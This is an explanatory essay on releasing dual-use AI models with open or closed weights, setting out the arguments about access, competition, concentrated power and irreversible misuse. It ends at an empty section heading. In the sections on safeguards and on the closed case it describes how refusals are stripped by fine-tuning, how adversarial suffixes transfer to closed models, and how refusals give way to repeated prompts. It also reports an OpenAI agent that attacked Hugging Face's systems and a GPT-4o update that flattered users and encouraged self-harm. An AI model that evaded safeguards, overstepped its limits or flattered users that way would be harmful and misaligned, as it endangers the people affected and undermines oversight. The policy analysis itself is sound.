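# Open or Closed Release of Dual-Use AI Models: The Dispute over Benefits and Harms

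## What open and closed models are, and what makes a model dual-use

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over and over until the model gets good at its task. The company that trained the model can then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed.

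The dispute over this choice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 over worries about malicious use, then released it later that year. Supporters of open release emphasize access, competition, research and spreading power more widely, while supporters of closed release emphasize that nobody can stop or reverse misuse once the file is out. They disagree most sharply about dual-use models, whose ordinary skills (writing software, explaining biology) could also help someone carry out a serious attack.

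### What a person can do with the weights

A customer of a closed model sends a request through an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program uses another) and receives an answer. According to a guide to the debate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer forbids, mediates or oversees any change to the model itself. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it on their own machines and under their own rules.

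Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer seeing what they type. They pay only for hardware and electricity, according to *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The hardware needed varies widely between models. OpenAI designed the smaller of its two open-weight gpt-oss models for computers with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and the larger runs on a single high-end graphics processor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes, and very few people own a machine that could hold it in memory. Most people would have to rent access to a model of that size, but they can rent it from companies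 other than the developer. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies offering K3 on the day its weights came out.

Someone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that already work, so it takes far less computing than the original training. It can add a skill, change the model's style or stop it from refusing certain requests. Further training can also improve a model a great deal. Z.ai, a Chinese company, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every gain to the later training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public by then, so an outsider could have tried the same thing, though few outsiders have Z.ai's computers or its stock of training tasks.

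A researcher with the weights can also inspect the model, by watching the numbers inside it as it runs or by switching parts of it off to see what changes. A customer of an API typically sees only outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, meaning close to the most capable in existence.

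Finally, people can copy the file like any other, and nobody can recall the copies. People downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in one month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model's page there also links to three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which are compressed to fit on smaller machines by storing each number less precisely.

### The range from closed to open source

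Some models are used only inside the company that made them. Others, like Claude and the main GPT models, are available to the public through an app or an API. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data or the full training code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in this group. Nvidia also publishes much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models. The most open models are released with their weights, data and code. They include EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo family, which Lambert helped to build.

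Licences vary too. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and gpt-oss uses the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which let people use, change, sell and pass on the model with almost no conditions. Other developers write their own terms. Moonshot requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with it before using Kimi K3 commercially. Meta attaches a list of forbidden uses to Llama.

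In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a standard for the strict end of the range, the Open Source AI Definition. It is based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Exercising all four requires more than the weights. InfoQ (2024) reported that a developer must also publish the complete code for processing the data and training the model, along with detailed information about the data. The release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition* required that information to be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

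The definition lets developers keep training data private in some cases, which was its most disputed provision. Some people wanted every model called open source to come with all of its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that a hospital cannot legally hand out patient records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested the definition on real models, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. The definition contains no safety requirements, and the Initiative regards responsible release as a separate discussion, so a model can meet the standard and still be dangerous to publish.

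For someone who already has a model's weights, the training data and code mostly help explain why the model is the way it is. Researchers working with Olmo added new information to its training data and then watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at different points in training, and could not have done this with finished weights alone.

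In everyday use, though, "open source" usually means open weights. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, called the model open source, although its developer, according to Willison, consistently writes "open weight" in its own materials. The looser usage comes from software, where publishing the source code gives people nearly everything they need. Confusing the two terms does limited harm in arguments about misuse, because an attacker who wants to run a model or strip out its refusals needs the weights but not the original training data. It is more misleading in arguments about research or transparency, where a speaker can claim the benefits of full open source for a model that offers only some of them.

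### What makes a model dual-use

"Dual-use" is a term from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) carried it over to AI. Under the order, a dual-use foundation model had to meet several conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning patterns from the data itself, without human labels).
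- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes are the weights.
- It could serve a wide range of purposes.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control by deception.

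A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had fitted it with safeguards. This rule and the wording about easy modification meant that the order classed a model by what it could do after someone had tampered with it. That seems the right test for open-weight models, since someone will tamper with them.

The size threshold has held up less well. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open weights under the order. Its report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, notes that newer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters can match older ones that needed more. NTIA's *Glossary* adds that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities, so the dual-use label does not fit all general-purpose AI.

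President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the idea survived. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409 of 2026 as treating the most advanced systems as potential dual-use tools, under the new name "covered frontier models".

Software security shows why good and bad uses of a model are hard to separate. Suppose a program has a flaw in how it reads image files. A defender and an attacker must both find the faulty code, work out what kind of image triggers the flaw, and build one to prove the problem is real. Their work differs only at the end, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker turns the resulting crash into a way to break in. A model that can do the shared work can provide most of what either needs, and their requests often look the same.

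GLM-5.3 is an example of a dual-use model. Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities, and the company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also became better at exploiting flaws, beyond what its designers had aimed for.

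### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers of closed models stack several safeguards on top of each other. Publishing the weights does not affect them all equally.

Trained refusals are the most familiar safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model to turn down dangerous requests, which changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals too. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that a few dozen training examples can undo current fine-tuned defences within minutes. In 2026 a team led from the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and got past the protections of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Researchers have also removed refusals from closed models through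 the fine-tuning services that companies sell.

Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block any that look dangerous. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter off. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends filters against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and for honest companies that want to build the model into a product.

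The developer of a closed model can monitor its use because every request passes through the developer's servers. This lets the developer look for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account working through the stages of an attack over several weeks. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer doesn't see their requests. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own customers, but a customer it bans can go to another host or run the model independently.

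OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The developer of an open-weight model can run such identity checks only before publishing the weights. After that, it no longer controls who uses the model, so account bans don't work either.

The biggest loss for a developer that releases a model openly may be the ability to patch or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version or take down the download page, but it could not change the copies that people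 already had.

Licence terms still apply on paper after a model is released openly. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A large firm with lawyers will probably respect such a policy, but a criminal won't. Lambert also notes that courts have yet to test many of the custom licences.

Data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training, is the safeguard that best resists tampering, because the model never learns the material. In work by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. However, a determined person can still try to teach the model the missing material, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate skills as entangled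 as attacking and defending software.

Another precaution is to audit the model before release, and publishing the weights afterward doesn't make the audit less useful. Testers with full access can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure the worst it can do. The UK AI Security Institute counts such audits, like data filtering, among the most important techniques for open-weight models. An audit can't protect a model after release, but its results can give the developer reason not to release it.

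### Marginal risk and capability lag

How much the lost safeguards matter depends on what people could already do without the model. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. NTIA framed its study around marginal risk but conceded that it is extremely difficult to quantify.

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. During this lag, the safeguards on closed models can keep a new ability from most would-be attackers. Once an open-weight model catches up, an attacker refused by one company can download that model instead.

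### From LLaMA to GLM-5.3

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a model with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face and that Meta filed takedown requests. CyberScoop still found the model easily available through torrents, a form of file-sharing with no central server to shut down. In June 2023 members of a U.S. Senate subcommittee wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks, given the model's "unrestrained availability". In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2.

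DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. Chinese companies have dominated open release since then. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, all but one of the entries after R1 are from Chinese companies.

The two gpt-oss models, released on 5 August 2025, were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one performs at close to the level of o4-mini, one of the company's closed models.

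Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, and was the largest open-weight model released up to then.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks later, on 14 August 2026, but held back the weights. The company judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, it let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights, having already acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used them after their release.

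## The case for open release: access, competition and the spread of power

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models, which Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, shared on X. Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, as Lichtenberg reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). In the launch version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

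Besides Nvidia, the launch signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. OpenAI had joined by the next day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32 signatories. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Interconnects AI, the business behind Nathan Lambert's newsletter. Anthropic had still not signed and had published its own position, as Willison notes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

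Many of these companies have a financial stake in the question. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia does well when many firms train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Elizabeth Seger, who studies AI policy at the British think tank Demos, explained the general strategy in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*. A company that sells computing wants models to be cheap, just as a ketchup maker wants burgers to be cheap. Signing also didn't commit anyone to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign and still keep their best models closed. The length of the list therefore proves little, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

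### Lower cost and wider access

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. Any company with the right hardware can sell access to a published model, and competition among these hosts lowers prices. The developer of a closed model alone decides who may sell it. Licences that set conditions for large hosts, such as Moonshot's, weaken this effect somewhat.

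The fullest recent figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and signed the letter, so it is not neutral, but it does report results that weaken its case for openness. In the September edition, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on an index of general ability and cost 60 percent as much. Four closed models topped that index, followed by four open ones. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by a little over four months, which is close to the estimate from the research group Epoch AI and shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite. The gap widens again each time a closed developer releases a new model.

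The averages hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, and came first in a blind vote by developers on website code. But Anthropic's Fable 5 clearly beat it on expert-graded professional work. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89 percent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 percent. Mozilla warns that vendors ran most of the tests in its comparison.

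Lambert supports open models but doesn't expect them to match closed ones in every area. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he predicted that closed models would make large advances during 2026 in areas where open ones were unlikely to follow, and that people would need to fund and use open models differently. Cheap access to open models can still be valuable if he is right. A company that sorts invoices, for example, needs a model that does this well and gains nothing from paying for one that can also do research mathematics.

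*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal ability. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Open release doesn't account for all of that drop, since chips and training methods also improved. In August 2026, however, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6.

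A model with cheap weights may still be expensive to run as a service. SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. More of them used open models (79 percent) than closed ones (71 percent), but fewer had put an open model into production (51 percent, against 63 percent for closed models). As obstacles, 27 percent named the cost of computing and 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, while only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the organisations able to turn published weights into a working service as an "important but small subset" of AI customers. The rest can rent an open model from a host, which gives them the lower price but not all the privacy of running it themselves.

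### Competition with closed developers

Cheap open models could also hold down the price of closed ones. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would pay ten times today's prices for AI without thinking twice. If a handful of companies sold every good model, they could raise prices most of the way to what customers like him would pay. An open model that is nearly as good limits those increases, because customers will switch once the closed model's extra quality is no longer worth its extra price.

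Some evidence suggests that open and closed models compete. Demirer and colleagues, whose work Björkegren cites, found that open models' share of one marketplace changes with their price and ability relative to closed models.

But many customers still pay much more for closed models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle reports that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue there, and cost six times as much as open models on average. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. More expensive models tend to be better, so this comparison between models probably understates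 how much customers care about price. Still, it suggests that open models compete hardest for cheap, high-volume work and put less pressure on prices for the most valuable work.

Usage has since moved toward open models. In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that they accounted for about a third of real-world AI work but only 4 percent of the revenue. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and its figures leave out usage bought directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so open models probably have a smaller share of the whole market than of OpenRouter's usage.

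Björkegren looked for a wider economic effect in bond prices by comparing 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release and fell by about as much around the typical closed one. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI differently. Björkegren cautions that the sample is small and that the release dates might coincide with other news, so the result is suggestive at most.

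### Control over data and suppliers

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. It can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes, while a customer of a closed model has to accept whatever the supplier changes, forbids or discontinues. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists cost, privacy and ownership of such decisions among the reasons people adopt open models.

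In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied why people run AI models themselves. They analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who do this. Members wanted reliability, privacy, the chance to experiment, and freedom from refusals they found heavy-handed. The difficulty of learning to run models put people off, as did the better performance of closed models on some tasks. A forum of enthusiasts won't represent ordinary businesses, but Mozilla's survey found similar motives among developers, whose top reasons for choosing a model were cost and privacy.

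Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. An OpenAI agent got out of control during a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. It then used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no stolen credentials or attacker data had to go to another company. The case shows how a supplier's rules, written for customers in general, can fail one customer at a bad moment. Ng takes it as proof that openness helps defenders, which is a broader claim than the case supports.

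### Safety research and outside scrutiny

The letter's signatories also say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Open weights let outsiders look for such failures without the developer's permission. Everyone can test the same unchanging copy, so a second team can check the first team's findings. Ng says this openness "casts sunlight" on the technology. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which outsiders used open models to find weaknesses in safeguards and to develop fine-tuning methods that made models safer.

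It is less clear how much of this work needs the weights of the largest models. In an interview with Filan (2023), Seger argued that researchers were still struggling to understand small models from the inside, so lack of access to the biggest ones wasn't what held them back. Filan replied that researchers can't use small models alone to study what changes as models grow. He also described how colleagues found ways to beat KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, using weak opponents that confuse it. In principle they only needed to play against the program, but having their own copy made it practical to play the enormous number of games required.

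Seger thought open release probably did more for outside evaluation than for any other benefit. She also thought other kinds of access could preserve most of open release's value for safety research.

Releasing weights also leaves much about a model undisclosed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. An auditor can measure whether one of these models treats two groups of people differently, but may never learn what in the data caused the difference.

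### Languages and regions the market neglects

Companies put their effort into languages whose speakers can pay. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the country's indigenous language, which has almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a phone camera to check cassava plants for disease, even where there is no signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Few communities could afford to do that, but one that starts from existing open weights only has to add what is missing, such as recordings of its language.

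The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Openness is only part of the solution, though. Some r/LocalLLaMA members found closed models better at handling many languages. The Māori project also limits openness, because its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

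More importantly for dual-use models, these systems are mostly small or specialised. The benefits of a cassava model are a poor reason to publish a model that can break into computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts access for developing regions among the main benefits of openness, but adds that these benefits don't settle whether to release any particular model.

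Governments also worry about depending on foreign companies. According to Mozilla, 47 countries restrict foreign processing of critical work, and an open model lets them do that work at home. Surman (2026), Mozilla's president, wants "middle powers" such as Canada and the EU countries to build open AI together as an alternative to Silicon Valley and China's labs. For now they would mostly be using Chinese models, since Chinese companies built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August. A country that adopts a Chinese model can keep its copy forever, but it still relies on the developer for the next version.

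### The argument from concentrated power

Many supporters would favour open release even if it saved nobody any money, because they fear what happens if a few companies control AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will come to depend on AI for work, education and dealings with the state, so whoever sets the terms of access to it will have power over much else.
2. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few organisations can do it.
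3. If they all keep their weights, everyone else must accept their terms. They can raise prices, turn away a customer, forbid a use or change how the model behaves.
4. Trusting them to be fair is not enough, because leaders change and companies come under pressure from investors and governments.
5. Published weights give everyone else a fallback that no company can withdraw.
6. That fallback restrains closed developers even when most people never use it, since a developer that abuses its position can lose its customers.

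Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, emphasizes the fourth step most. He accepts that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful people facing hard problems, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He argues that a company that controls access to the most advanced technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He objects less to any particular decision than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people rely on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. An essay from Chatham House goes further and claims that only wider access to AI can reduce the risk of concentrated power.

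Ng also accuses closed developers of stoking fear to win regulation that would hobble their competitors. An essay in Tech Policy Press presenting Mozilla's view makes a similar point about money, saying that open models do a third of the work for 4 percent of the revenue, a gap it calls "the prize". Closed developers do have an obvious interest in restrictions on open models, and Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in avoiding them, but neither interest is much evidence of whether a given model is dangerous.

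The fifth step is the most open to criticism. With a model as large as Kimi K3, only people who can pay for the computing can use the fallback. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reviews studies in which computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies among users of open models too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that developers still decide what to release, when, and which values to train into it. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), Atkinson argues that open models have not genuinely disrupted the companies that already dominated the market.

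Seger called the spread of control a "second order effect" of releasing models. More people build things and the large labs face more competition, which spreads influence. She separates four things people mean by democratising AI: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and wider say over decisions. Publishing weights mainly helps with development. Taxing AI companies and redistributing the money would share profits more directly, and a public with a real say might vote against releasing a dangerous model. She also thinks open release will do little to weaken the leading companies if most of the value lies in models that cost billions to train, because hardly anyone else could afford to compete.

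Supporters can answer that a fallback doesn't have to make everyone equal. A hospital that can't run K3 can rent it from one of several hosts, and if Moonshot stops publishing weights, the hospital still has the version it uses today. This is a good answer for ordinary services, where a model several months behind is usually good enough. It is weaker where power comes from having the best model first, as it might in cyber operations or AI research, because an open model that arrives four months later doesn't protect anyone during those months.

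### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The signatories open their letter by writing that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight corporate control. Code from that movement now supports most of the internet, and the US military uses it too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* similarly argues that free alternatives pushed closed developers to keep innovating, and that many of them learned to profit from open source.

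The comparison is fairly good on economics, though volunteers can write software on ordinary computers and can't train K3 on them. It is weaker on security. A programmer who finds a flaw in open code can usually see which lines cause it, rewrite them and send the correction to the project's maintainers, who publish an update for everyone. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. A harmful behaviour may depend on millions of numbers that also contribute to useful behaviours, and changing them can break something else. Seger told Filan that a model's vulnerabilities are still easy to find but much harder to fix, so publication may help attackers more than it would with ordinary software.

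Updates are also a problem, because people who already have a copy of an open model must choose to install the corrected version. The same is true of downloaded software, which Seger notes many people never update. But someone running a web server wants the patch because the flaw puts her own server at risk, whereas someone using a model to write malware doesn't want a version that refuses to do so.

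The Go program KataGo shows how open-source development can work for AI when everyone involved wants the same thing. Its developers tried to fix the weaknesses found by Filan's colleagues, who then tested each fix and published the results. Users want the program to play well, so they have good reason to install the improvements.

Supporters reply that closed models also have weaknesses. Thieves can steal the weights, customers can misuse the model, and a flaw can go unnoticed because few people can look for it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. Even if nobody can patch the copies already in circulation, outside researchers can find problems the developer missed and build safeguards for the next model. This protects honest users better over time, but anyone who prefers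 the old version can keep using it.

Seger thinks people overstate how irreversible a release is. If Hugging Face and GitHub take a model down, most casual misusers will never find it, though someone determined still can, as the LLaMA torrents showed. She believes open release does more good than harm in the vast majority of cases. In her experience, nearly everyone at workshops on the subject accepts that there might one day be a model nobody should be able to download. They disagree about how capable it would have to be and how soon it might arrive.

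## The case for keeping dangerous models closed: misuse that cannot be undone

Seger was also the lead author of the fullest early argument for keeping such a model closed, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They accept that open release had done much more good than harm for most software and AI up to then. But they expected that some models would soon be dangerous enough for the harm to outweigh the good, and they argued that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". They were concerned about harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which they thought the models of 2023 probably couldn't cause. CSET quotes their conclusion as the case against opening models, and quotes Ng and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in favour.

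By the summer of 2026, people were applying the same argument to existing models. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the risk of releasing the weights of models that are good at hacking. On 27 July Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained why his company had not signed the open letter. In mid-August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote *The Defender's Window*, an essay urging companies to fix their security before attackers get better models.

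Put together, their case rests on five premises:

1. Some models can seriously help someone carry out an attack.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody can watch what people do with a copy on their own machines.
4. A developer can't take a release back.
5. A few attackers are enough to do great harm.

If all five are true of a model, a developer who releases its weights can't keep them from the few people who would do the most damage, see what those people are doing, or stop them later. On this view, the developer should withhold the weights at least until defences improve.

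### What supporters of openness accept

Supporters of openness who know the technology mostly accept the premises about safeguards, monitoring and irreversibility. Casper and twenty-one co-authors agree on all three in their paper. The group includes a researcher at Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

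There is strong evidence that users can remove the safeguards on open models. Seger and colleagues reported that a user could turn off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise, but according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it has recently become much easier and more popular.

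AISI hardly needed to remove any safeguards from DeepSeek's V4-Pro to test it on hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a finished program functions, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, added to a forbidden request, made the models comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, although the researchers didn't have those models' weights.

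The lack of monitoring makes misuse harder to study as well as to stop. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to learn how far open models have spread and what people do with them, which makes it difficult to weigh harms against benefits. A low number of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. But it is not evidence of danger either, so people who want to keep models closed still have to show that the danger is real.

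### The argument from irreversibility

Seger and colleagues write that open release has no "undo" function. This matters because a developer has to decide whether to release a model using what it knows at the time, and may turn out to be wrong.

Developers can underestimate a model's capabilities. Brockman writes that the case Ng cites, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". OpenAI says it is now strengthening its safety requirements. According to a reporter's notes quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, it has also permanently deactivated the model involved. It could not have done that if it had published the model's weights.

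A model that a developer correctly judges safe at release can also become dangerous a year later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans, made this point to NTIA during its study of open weights (MIRI, 2024). People keep finding new ways to prompt a model, fine-tune it and connect it to other software. These can bring out abilities that nobody saw before release, because testers could use only the techniques they knew about.

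A developer that withholds its weights can therefore still publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are public. Seger notes that taking a model off the main websites reduces this problem a little, but the argument for keeping models closed is mainly about determined attackers.

### What supporters of openness dispute

Supporters of open release have long disputed the claim that models seriously help attackers. AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* criticizes an MIT study that warned about bioweapons without checking what people could already find online. Follow-up studies by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI compared participants who had a language model with those who had only the internet, and neither found that the first group did significantly better.

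Those results came from much weaker models and concerned biology. It has become hard to deny that open models have serious hacking abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete working attacks on software without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself held the model back because it was so good at building such attacks. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng denies that openness makes technology more dangerous on balance, but he doesn't deny that the models can hack.

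The claim that a few attackers are enough is also disputed. Seger and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds that running a model costs far less than training one. They estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, while running it cost at most six cents for a 750-word prompt. Running a scam on millions of people still takes a lot of computing, but an attacker looking for one critical flaw in a power grid might need only a few good answers.

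In biology, the argument is about who can get a model's help. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Amodei, imagines "a genius in everyone's pocket" that could guide an unskilled person step by step through making a weapon. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, quotes the passage and objects that the essay never mentions open models. The post argues that Amodei relies on keeping bad actors away from powerful models, but that open models give them access by default.

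The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and that the median attack without state backing on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so some early attack will kill a few people, and governments will panic and ban everything long before anyone can wipe out a town. The main weakness, he admits, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack first to serve as a warning. Another weakness is that publication is irreversible, so attackers would keep their copies of published models even if a ban after the first attack stopped the next release.

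### How much time a closed model can buy

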